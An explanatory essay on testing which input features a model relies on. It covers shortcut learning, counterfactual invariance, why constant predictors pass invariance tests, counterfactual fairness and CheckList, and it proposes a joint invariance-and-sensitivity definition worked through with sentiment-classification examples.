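# Counterfactual invariance and counterfactual sensitivity as a joint test of which features a model relies on

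## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A model relies on a feature of its input if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change the model's output. Reliance matters because a model can reach correct answers using features that stop being predictive in new settings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A tester can detect this kind of reliance by editing the input and checking how the prediction changes, but has to know how a good model would respond to the same edit.

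A sentiment classifier is a model that reads a text and outputs "positive" or "negative" according to the opinion in it. For "the pizza was amazing", it should output "positive". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion just as favourable, so the output should not change. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes the opinion unfavourable, so the output should change to "negative". Eisenstein (2022) uses this example in *Informativeness and Invariance* to argue that a word can be associated with a label for different reasons.

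The original sentence is the anchor, the input that someone edits to make new versions. A feature is any property of the input that can vary, such as the noun, the adjective, the presence of a negation, or the length. The labelling oracle, in practice a rule or a panel of people, determines the correct answer for any input. A label-preserving edit, such as replacing "pizza" with "movie", leaves the oracle's answer the same. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" is a label-changing edit, a small change that makes a different answer correct.

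The same edit can preserve one label and change another. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of restaurant reviews in which crowdworkers rewrote one aspect of a review (food, service, ambiance or noise) and left the rest alone. Five other people then rated each text, so the oracle is a panel. In the paper's introductory example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" earns four stars out of five, and making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two. That edit changes the label for a model that predicts the overall rating, but not for one that predicts only the opinion of the service, since the waiter is still rude.

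Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions; a shortcut feature is the feature such a rule uses. If most pizza reviews in the training data happen to be positive, the word "pizza" can become a shortcut feature. The field has not settled on a formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in current use: a feature that fails when the data distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports a similar range of meanings for "spurious correlation", the usual name for a correlation that a model should not use. The definitions more or less agree on the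 pizza example but disagree on harder cases, especially negation.

### Why test accuracy hides the feature

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by counting its correct answers on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Suppose the training data contains only "the pizza was amazing" and "the movie was dull". A classifier that uses only the noun and one that uses only the adjective will give the same output on every test example. Both will score 100%, and a larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish them.

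Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location alone is enough to solve this task on ordinary test data. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, the network's performance fell to random guessing, showing that it had learned to rely on location.

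*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a short piece of algebra to compare two scores meant to measure a review's opinion of the service. Let T be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let N be the same for the food. The first score is T, and the second is T + 0.5N. The second score is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every review that does not, so it ranks reviews by service as perfectly as T does. Both scores therefore reach the maximum AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. However, changing whether a review praises the food changes only the second score.

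Real classifiers behave this way too. Klein trained linear probes to read a review's opinion of the service from the internal activations of two language models, using CEBaB reviews in which food and service sentiment agreed 90% of the time. On one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC. Edits that flipped only the food sentiment moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. The spread was wider on a second task, telling surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Almost every probe was near the maximum AUROC, but changing the subject's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap. The restaurant figures call for some caution because the two language-model judges that screened the edits jointly accepted only 41% of them. Even so, a probe's AUROC was a poor guide to how much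 the edits would move its score.

Breaking accuracy down by topic does not always reveal that a model relies on the topic. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied correlations between topic and sentiment. Yelp reviews that mention food lean positive, and so do IMDb film reviews that mention music. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small, older language model, on the film reviews, and it scored 91.6% on reviews without music and 88.9% on reviews with it. But the mention of music shifted accuracy on positive reviews, relative to negative ones, by 12 points. The two overall scores were close because gains on one class offset most of the losses on the other.

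A test set in which the correlation is reversed does better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews filtered so that every review mentioning ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low or middling one. They then tested on reviews with the opposite pattern, where a model that relies on ambiance loses accuracy. This works if the tester has already guessed the feature. It also compares different reviews, and those that mention ambiance may differ from the rest in other ways. Editing a single review avoids those other differences, as long as the edit changes nothing else.

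### Correlation, label and prediction

A model relies on a feature if changing the feature would change the model's prediction. Discussions of shortcuts often confuse this with whether the feature correlates with the label in the data, or whether changing the feature would change the correct label. We can measure the correlation by counting examples, without a model, while the oracle determines the correct label. Whether reliance is a fault depends on whether the correct label would also change. For example, a sentiment classifier should follow the adjective and ignore the noun.

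Abraham and colleagues use separate formulas for an edit's effect on the label and its effect on the model's prediction. If x is the anchor and x′ is the edited version, the effect on the label is f(x′) − f(x), where f is the human rating, and the effect on the model is N(x′) − N(x), where N is the model's output. In the lobster example, the human rating goes from 4 to 2, an effect of −2, so the output of a model of the overall rating should change too. For a model of service sentiment, the effect on the label is zero, so any change in the output is a fault, which is the fault Klein measured.

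*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between the predictor and the true label. Counterfactual invariance is a condition on the predictor. It requires that a prediction not change when someone changes a feature that should not matter and holds all else fixed. The intuition that changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should be harmless comes from what happens to the true label. The paper also leaves part of the judgment to the analyst, since a film's genre may be a reasonable clue to its rating in one application but not in another, and no formula will decide which.

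A feature's correlation with the label is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data with two features, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it less often. They varied how easily a network could extract each one. When the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier did. But the optimal classifier also relied on it somewhat, because the two features were correlated. So a feature can help a model reach its best accuracy on familiar data but reduce its accuracy on unfamiliar data, and calling reliance on that feature a fault assumes that the unfamiliar data matters.

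It can also be hard to decide whether a feature's relationship with the label is genuine. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a classifier to film reviews and found large positive weights on "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also on "animated" and "spielberg". They count a word's relationship with the label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. "Spielberg", a director's name, does not meet this definition. Negation is harder to classify, because "not" does not make a review negative by itself but is needed to read "not good" correctly.

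Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, given an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks both would produce the label. A director's name is low on both, so a model should be invariant to it. Negation is often high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the words around it. Both probabilities depend on context. "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" the sentiment depends on the title. An editor who swaps film titles on the assumption that they never matter will sometimes change the correct label without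 noticing.

### Eisenstein's pizza and sushi grammar

One influential position uses correlation as the only test of whether a feature is spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in complex language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. The word can appear under negation, in a metaphor or in sarcasm, and a competent reader would not rely on it alone. In their ideal dataset, all labels are equally likely given any single word. They concede that a system built only to sort film reviews may benefit from the correlation, but they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands language.

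Eisenstein replies that "pizza" and "amazing" still differ, because we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but not reviewers for whom "amazing" is an insult. He makes the difference exact with a toy grammar whose sentences have a noun phrase, a copula ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective. The sentiment depends on the copula and the adjective, and the noun determines only the target, which is what the sentence is about.

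The grammar first samples a noun and a sentiment together. Pizza with positive sentiment and sushi with negative sentiment each have probability (1 + α)/4, while pizza with negative and sushi with positive each have probability (1 − α)/4. Half of all sentences are therefore about pizza, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of those are positive, assuming that each choice always yields matching words and labels. When α is 0.8, 90% of pizza sentences and 10% of sushi sentences are positive, so a classifier that uses only the noun is 90% accurate, even though swapping the noun never changes the correct sentiment. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, with α at −0.8, the same classifier is 10% accurate.

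The opposite case needs negation. A positive sentence ends in "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence ends in "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. If both probabilities are one half and the two sentiments are equally common, the four endings are equally likely. Half of the sentences with "was" are then positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word alone predicts the sentiment better than chance, but the two together determine it, and changing either one flips it.

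| Edit | Positive share before and after, going by that word alone | Does the correct sentiment change? |
|---|---|---|
| "pizza" to "sushi", α = 0.8 | 90% and 10% | Never |
| "was" to "wasn't", β₊ = β₋ = ½ | 50% and 50% | Always |
| "delicious" to "disappointing", β₊ = β₋ = ½ | 50% and 50% | Always |

The balance at one half is fragile. Suppose one sentence in ten contains negation, whatever the sentiment, so that β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9. The copula alone still doesn't predict sentiment, but "delicious" now goes with positive sentiment 90% of the time. Few people would call this data biased, but it still violates the ideal of Gardner and colleagues. Each additional grammar rule adds more conditions of this kind, so almost every word in real text will correlate with the label to some degree.

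Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but far from sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, such as that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film. That seems right, and it means that much depends on the judgment of whoever decides which edits preserve the label.

How can a tester choose and score edits so that a model passes only if it ignores features that don't affect the correct answer and responds to those that do?

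## Why a constant predictor passes an invariance test

The simplest test uses only label-preserving edits and passes a model whose predictions never change. Veitch and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. Write X for the input, Y for the correct label, f for the model, and Z for a feature that should not influence the prediction, such as which dish a review is about. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. For the anchor "the pizza was amazing", X(pizza) is the anchor itself and X(sushi) is "the sushi was amazing". Counterfactual invariance to Z means that replacing one value of Z with another never changes the output:

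f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

The equation must hold for every pair of values z and z′, except in cases with probability zero. Z can also be broader than a word, such as a film's genre. X(romance) is then the review that the same person would have written had the film been a romance, and many of its words may differ. Swapping "Adam Sandler" for "Hugh Grant" is a rough way to produce that review by hand.

A constant predictor gives the same output c for every input, and the proof that it is invariant takes two lines:

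Let f(x) = c for every input x.

Then f(X(z)) = c = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

The proof works for any choice of Z. A constant predictor is therefore invariant to the dish and the genre, but also to the adjective, which should affect a sentiment classifier's output. The definition does not include the correct label Y. A classifier that outputs "positive" for every review will pass any test made up only of label-preserving edits.

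On this test, a constant predictor will even beat models trained to be invariant. Veitch and colleagues attached a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews, and sampled the reviews so that the choice of suffix correlated with the rating. They then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, with a penalty meant to make it ignore the suffix. When they swapped the suffixes, their best model changed its predicted label on 1.4% of the reviews, while a constant predictor would have changed it on none.

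### Measuring invariance without edits

A tester with only ordinary data never sees both X(z) and X(z′) for the same review. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived consequences of invariance, which they call signatures, that a tester can check without editing any reviews. The signature that applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

A film reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the review, so the opinion behind the star rating causes the text. An invariant model's predictions must then be independent of Z given Y. Among reviews with the same correct rating, the model must give each prediction at the same rate in every genre. People read a product review before voting on whether it is "helpful", so there the text causes the label. An invariant model's predictions must then be independent of Z outright, as long as selection into the dataset doesn't depend on both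 Z and Y.

A constant has both signatures, since it outputs c with probability one whatever the values of Z and Y. The same is true of the penalties that Veitch and colleagues add during training to enforce the signatures. These use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. With Z and Y each taking the values 0 and 1, the penalties are:

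marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1) )

conditional penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=0), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=1), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=1) )

When a predictor always outputs c, every distribution in these formulas puts all its probability on c, so the marginal penalty and both terms of the conditional penalty are 0.

Training can produce a constant predictor. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words in the second sentence are a known shortcut to "contradiction", so Z was the presence of such a word. The training objective was the usual prediction loss plus λ times the penalty. A moderate λ helped a lot, but when λ was too high, the model gave every input the same answer. They noticed this because they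 also measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and negation. It was 0 because a model that always gives the same answer is wrong on every example with a different label.

The signatures are still in use. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for models that must cope with data from changing sources, restates the theorem behind them and shows that if predictions are independent of the source given the label, a model's risk (its average loss) doesn't depend on how labels and sources are associated. This is a real form of robustness, but a constant predictor has it too. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is right on half the reviews in any dataset where half are positive.

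### What the accuracy requirement rules out

Veitch and colleagues do not propose invariance as a sufficient goal. Their main theorem about new domains covers the case where the causal relationships and the share of each label stay fixed, while the non-causal association between Y and Z may change. Under some further conditions on the causal structure, the invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the training data also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in the new domain.

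Choosing the invariant predictor with the lowest risk excludes the constant whenever a better invariant predictor exists. Let X⊥ be the part of the input that Z does not affect. Under squared error, the lowest-risk invariant predictor is E[Y | X⊥], the average label given that part. The best constant is E[Y], and its risk is Var(Y). The risk of E[Y | X⊥] is lower by Var(E[Y | X⊥]), which is positive unless the average label is the same for every value of X⊥. In Eisenstein's pizza and sushi grammar, the copula and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the noun swap changes neither. If the two sentiments are equally common and coded as 0 and 1, the best constant has a risk of 0.25 and the best invariant predictor has a risk of 0.

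The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Veitch and colleagues trained models on Amazon reviews in which sentiment correlated with the label, then tested them as the correlation weakened and reversed. On the "helpful" votes task, the model trained without a penalty did worse than chance when the correlation was most strongly reversed. The penalty that matched the causal structure gave better accuracy in the new domains but somewhat lower accuracy in the original one. So the fact that a constant predictor passes the invariance test is not an objection to the method as they use it.

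Because a constant predictor passes an invariance test, reporting invariance alone is inadequate: it leaves out the risk, or expected loss. Testers often want to check a finished model, when there is no training loss to rule out a constant predictor. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) introduces an automatic check of whether a trained model's behaviour stays the same when irrelevant features change. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) also measures counterfactual invariance in an already trained model. A constant predictor would show no violations on either measurement, so a tester has to report another measure alongside invariance.

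Accuracy is the obvious thing to add, and it does catch the constant. It is less good at showing which relevant feature a model follows. Suppose the correct label for a restaurant review is "positive" only if the review praises both the food and the service. In the test data, 45% of reviews praise both, 45% praise neither, 5% praise only the food and 5% only the service. Four models all ignore the reviewer's home town, which shouldn't matter:

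| Model | Predictions that change with the home town | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "negative" | 0% | 55% |
| Uses only the food | 0% | 95% |
| Uses only the service | 0% | 95% |
| Uses both | 0% | 100% |

The two models in the middle rely on different features but have the same scores. A tester could tell them apart by making the waiter rude in a glowing review, since the food-only model would still output "positive". This edit changes the label, and neither the invariance definition nor average accuracy requires testing such edits.

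A similar problem arises in training methods that compare data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. Its practical version, IRMv1, penalises a model if a small change to the final classifier would reduce the loss in any environment. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that this penalty can fail when the environments are very similar and spurious features are enough for a low loss. The penalty can then be small for a model that relies on spurious features, so a model can have low risk and appear invariant in the training hospitals but have neither property in a new one.

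More recent theory fixes in advance how much of the input the predictor must use. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies when an invariance criterion picks out the right features, described as a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input. The criterion succeeds if and only if the right subspace is the only k-dimensional one with no invariance gap. A constant predictor uses zero dimensions, so it is excluded whenever k is at least one. But this approach needs varied data. In a common setting where environments differ only in how spurious features shift with the label, the paper's sufficient condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. With ten input dimensions, three of them invariant, that means at least eight environments.

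### When a constant is the best available answer

A constant predictor is sometimes the better choice. A sentiment classifier that uses only the noun in Eisenstein's grammar can be 90% accurate where pizza reviews lean positive and sushi reviews lean negative. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, the same classifier is 10% accurate. A constant is 50% accurate in both places, so someone who doesn't know where the classifier will be used, and who cares most about the worst case, should prefer the constant.

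Veitch and colleagues prove a general version by considering every distribution that shares the causal structure of the training data and asking which predictor has the lowest risk on the worst of them. The core of the proof deals with an input that contains only effects of Z that do not bear on the label, so the only invariant predictors are constants. If a predictor f uses the input and has a lower risk than the constant c on some distribution, it must do better than c on some combinations of Z and Y. Flipping the label in each of these turns "pizza, positive" into "pizza, negative". On the flipped combinations f does worse than c, because any probability that it moved towards one label came from the other. The theorem assumes that no value of Z fixes the label completely, so the flipped combinations occur. Someone could select a dataset that contains only them, and f would have a higher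 risk than c on that dataset.

The argument requires the association between Z and Y to be purely spurious, meaning that once Z is known, the part of the input that Z does not affect contains all the information the input has about the label. Veitch and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and the input X is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. When Y is 1, changing Z changes X, so only constant predictors are invariant. But X = 1 guarantees that Y = 1 in every domain, and a rule that uses this fact is always better than the constant. If Y and Z are independent fair coins, guessing that Y equals X is right 75% of the time, while a constant guess is right half the time.

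Requiring invariance would therefore discard good evidence. The tester's mistake in this example would be the choice of Z, because a part of the input that both Z and the label affect can still be useful. The invariance score would not reveal this mistake.

### How often nothing but a constant is invariant

The constant predictor is more than a minor nuisance because useful invariant predictors can be rare. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this for a large class of causal models, those in which every variable is discrete, meaning that it takes separate values such as 0, 1 and 2. For almost all such models, the invariant functions are exactly those that use only variables Z does not affect, directly or through other variables (Proposition 4.6). If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant.

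"Almost all" means all except a set of measure zero, such as a curve on a page, which has no area. Once the causal graph is fixed, a discrete causal model is a finite list of probabilities, one for each setting of the background noise. If a function f uses some variable D that Z affects, then "f is invariant" is a polynomial equation in those probabilities. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Fawkes and Evans rule out the first case by building a model in which f is not invariant. Because f uses D, its output differs between some two values of D when the other inputs stay fixed. In their model, changing Z switches D between those two values and leaves the other inputs alone. Only finitely many functions exist on a finite set of inputs, so the exceptions for all of them together still have measure zero.

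Another example in their paper shows an exception. Z is a fair coin, and X = 2Z + N, where N is another fair coin. Changing Z from 0 to 1 adds exactly 2 to X, turning 0 into 2 or 1 into 3. This doesn't change whether X is odd or even, so a function that returns only whether X is odd or even is invariant to Z without being constant, even though Z affects X. The exception is fragile, because the function would no longer be invariant if changing Z added 1 instead of 2 even one time in a hundred.

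It is less clear how much of this applies to text. The theorem could apply, since text is discrete, but it describes what happens across all possible models, and the process that produces film reviews is not drawn at random from them. Deliberate edits are also much more orderly than a random model. An editor who replaces "pizza" with "sushi" leaves "amazing" unchanged, so a classifier that uses only the adjective is invariant to that edit by design. The classifier is the same whether we describe the adjective as a variable that Z does not affect or the whole sentence as one variable with a lucky regularity like the one in the odd-and-even example.

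The result matters more when Z is broad. If the film had been a romance instead of a comedy, the reviewer might have changed the jokes, the comparisons and the adjectives. Little in the text would then be free of Z, and an exactly invariant model would have little to use. But a classifier that changed its answer on one review in a thousand would fail the definition and still be good in practice. Fawkes and Evans leave open which models beyond the discrete ones allow invariant functions that are not constant. The proposition is a reason to worry about requiring exact invariance to broad features, but I don't think it shows that sentiment classifiers must be either constant or wrong.

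### Independence tests and the degree of invariance

Fawkes and Evans also examine what passing an independence test implies. A model that fails the test cannot be invariant, but passing it does not guarantee anything about how often an edit will change the prediction. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" for short reviews of pizza and long reviews of sushi, and "negative" for the rest. If half the reviews of each dish are short, it outputs "positive" for half the pizza reviews and half the sushi reviews. Its predictions are therefore independent of the dish, but swapping the dish without changing the length flips every prediction.

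The paper's own example has the same structure. It takes two binary variables, Z and an outcome that Z may affect, and lists every causal model that would produce the same observed data. When the outcome is a fair coin independent of Z, the probability that it stays the same under a change of Z can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the model. The paper concludes that no set of independences bounds the degree of invariance, and extends this result to non-constant predictors with two possible outputs.

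Veitch and colleagues say that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient. In their experiments, the matching penalty made models less sensitive to edits, while the mismatched penalty sometimes made them more sensitive. The penalties can therefore be useful in training, but testing how a model responds to an edit requires making the edit, because an independence test can give a perfect score both to a constant predictor and to a model whose answer changes with every edit.

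### The same constant in counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness has the same form as counterfactual invariance, with a protected attribute such as race or sex in place of Z. It requires that a prediction about a person stay the same had the attribute been different. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the definition to Kusner and colleagues in 2017 and repeats that a predictor can simply meet it by using only features that the attribute does not affect. A constant predictor meets the definition this way because it uses no features.

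Silva (2024), who helped write the 2017 paper, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a predictor built by flipping a coin is counterfactually fair. Its loss will be high, but the definition restricts which information a predictor may use and leaves the choice of loss to someone else. The defence from risk minimisation works for the same reason. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) notes that as the weight on fairness goes to infinity, a model can learn a constant function, which brings its fairness loss to exactly 0 but performs unacceptably. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) includes a constant predictor among its baselines and scores prediction error separately from fairness, so its results show the poor performance that a fairness score alone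 would hide.

Minimising risk does not rule out a constant predictor if it is the only fair option. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score, where race affects the score through educational opportunity. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that admitted everyone with the same probability. Another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

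For the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission, fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance the same applicants would have had if their race were different. If those counterfactual applicants could have had any test score, the average covers everyone in the other group, and it can equal the maximum only if everyone in that group also has the highest chance. Applying the requirement again extends this to all applicants, so everyone has the same chance of admission. As in the odd-and-even example, an exact regularity would allow an exception. If race shifted every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could meet the requirement with admission thresholds that differ by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regularity to be unusual.

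Someone who knows each person's counterfactual can also make a model invariant without making it constant. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) combines an ordinary model's predictions for the actual and counterfactual versions of a person. The same method works for a noun swap. If a classifier gives "the pizza was amazing" a 0.9 chance of being positive and "the sushi was amazing" 0.7, averaging the two gives 0.8 whichever sentence is the anchor. The result is invariant to the dish and can still change with the adjective. This method usually lowers accuracy on the original data, and the paper proves that the smallest possible loss depends entirely on how strongly the label depends on the protected attribute.

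## Adding label-changing edits to the definition

The joint definition adds label-changing edits to the invariance test, so a constant predictor no longer passes. Let O(x) be the label that the labelling oracle assigns to an input x. For an anchor x, let K(x) be a set of label-preserving edits, so O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in K(x), and let C(x) be a set of label-changing edits, so O(x′) ≠ O(x) for every x′ in C(x). If the anchor is "the pizza is great", K(x) could contain "the sushi is great", and C(x) could contain "the pizza is awful" and "the pizza isn't great".

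A model f satisfies the joint definition at x if two conditions hold:

Invariance: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in K(x).

Sensitivity: f(x) = O(x) and f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ in C(x).

The invariance condition is Veitch and colleagues' equation, applied to a list of edits instead of every value of a feature. The sensitivity condition excludes a constant predictor if C(x) contains at least one edit, because O(x) and O(x′) differ and a constant cannot equal both. If C(x) is empty, the sensitivity condition excludes nothing, and the constant predictor passes again.

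Together, the two conditions imply that a model is correct on the anchor and on every edit in the two lists, provided the anchor has at least one label-changing edit. Sensitivity implies that the model's answer at the anchor is correct, and invariance then implies that its answers on the label-preserving edits are correct too, since f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) = O(x′).

### Requiring only a response or a direction

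Testers often use a weaker condition than sensitivity. One such condition requires only that the prediction change, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x) for every x′ in C(x). A constant model fails this condition, but a model can meet it with wrong answers. In the restaurant review whose rating falls from four stars to two when the lobster becomes terrible, a model that changes its prediction from four stars to five meets the condition for that edit.

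Another option is to require the model's output to change in the expected direction. If the model outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how positive a review is, changing "great" to "awful" should lower it. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would meet this requirement, even though a classifier that outputs "positive" for any score above 0.5 would give the same answer both times.

Requiring only that the output change after an edit makes sense when there is no oracle to supply the correct output. *GENIE* (2026) presents a measure of how novel a document is along features such as its plot, and nobody knows the correct novelty score of a story. The paper therefore pairs two tests on 100 documents written by a language model. The score for a feature should change significantly after an edit to that feature and stay statistically equivalent after a paraphrase. The edits also had to leave all other features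 unchanged, which proved difficult for plot, social atmosphere and perspective. If an edit to the plot also changes the atmosphere, either could have caused a change in the score.

A directional score also needs a baseline. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) evaluates models that judge how persuasive an image is and give reasons. The test edits the visual evidence that a model cited and awards a point if the prediction moves in the expected direction by any amount. The average score was 66.7%, compared with 46.1% for random edits and 49.1% for visible edits designed to leave the persuasiveness unchanged. Predictions that drifted at random would score about 50%, so the cited evidence did matter, but by less than 66.7% suggests. The paper also tries a stricter version that requires the prediction to move by more than 0.1.

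### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known tests of this kind. Its method for testing language models, CheckList, borrows from software engineering and has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor". An invariance test applies edits that preserve the label and requires the prediction to stay the same. A directional expectation test applies edits that should change the label in a known way.

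The invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions with each other, so they don't need labelled data. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled tweets to airlines. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies CheckList to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, notes a resulting limitation, which is that CheckList tests whether two outputs are related in the right way but not whether either is correct.

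In the invariance tests, a model failed if its prediction changed and the probability changed by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model, as it was in late 2019, failed on 20.8% of tweets when the testers switched one place name for another. In one directional test, they added a phrase such as "You are lame" to each tweet, and a model failed if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's model failed 34.6% of the time. A constant predictor would never fail either test, because its score never changes and the directional test doesn't require the score to fall.

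This leniency makes sense because some scores have no room to fall. One of the tweets already complains that the airline's service "sucks", and if a model gives it the lowest possible score, adding an insult cannot lower that score. Requiring a strict fall would count the model's correct behavior as a failure. Sensitivity as defined above avoids the problem differently, because adding an insult to a negative tweet leaves the correct label at "negative" and so belongs in K(x).

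Some of CheckList's directional tests have a target label instead of a direction. In one example, a model has to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Replacing "Donald Trump" with "John Green" in only one of them should make the pair non-duplicates. BERT failed this test 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa, a similar model, 30.1%. A model that always answers "not duplicates" would never fail this test, but it would fail every case of another directional test, which pairs a question with its own paraphrase and expects "duplicates". Because the two tests have opposite targets, any model that always gives the same answer fails one of them, even though neither test checks the answer on the anchor (the unedited pair).

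A classifier that always outputs "positive" fails CheckList as a whole, because the minimum functionality tests have labels and the classifier gets "I despised that aircraft" wrong. It can pass if someone uses only the invariance and directional tests, which is tempting because they need no labels.

### Eight sentences and five predictors

A small example shows what each requirement allows. It uses the sentences that combine a noun ("pizza" or "sushi"), a copula ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("great" or "awful"), such as "the pizza isn't great". As in Eisenstein's grammar, a sentence is positive if it contains "is great" or "isn't awful", and negative otherwise. Counting "isn't awful" as positive is a simplification, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept either "positive" or "neutral" for such phrases.

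Changing one word in any of the eight sentences produces another of the eight. This gives twelve pairs, four each for the noun, the adjective and the copula. The two sentences in a pair have the same correct label if they differ in the noun, and different labels if they differ in the adjective or the copula.

We can compare five predictors. The constant predictor always outputs "positive". The noun-only rule outputs "positive" when the noun is "pizza", and the adjective-only rule outputs "positive" when the adjective is "great". The correct rule outputs the oracle's label, and the reversed rule outputs the opposite label.

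| Predictor | Accuracy | Noun pairs: same output | Adjective pairs: output changes | Adjective pairs: both right | Copula pairs: output changes | Copula pairs: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Noun-only | 50% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Adjective-only | 50% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
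| Correct rule | 100% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Reversed rule | 0% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The reversed rule ignores the noun and responds to every change of adjective or copula, so it passes both the invariance test and the response test even though it gets every sentence wrong. This is why the sensitivity condition includes f(x) = O(x). With only two labels, the condition requires nothing else beyond a response, because a model that is right before a label-changing edit and then changes its answer must be right afterward. With three or more labels, the model can change from the right answer to a wrong one, so the tester has to check its answers both before and after the edit.

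In a sense, the reversed rule is a good model with its output labels swapped. It relies on exactly the features it should, and a developer could fix it with one line of code. A response test is a fair way to tell which features a model uses, but it can't show whether the model uses them correctly.

CheckList's lenient directional test makes the opposite mistake. It rejects the reversed rule, whose output rises whenever it should fall, but accepts the constant rule, whose output never changes. Requiring the output to move in the right direction would exclude both. With two labels and no intermediate scores, this is the same as requiring the right answer both before and after the edit.

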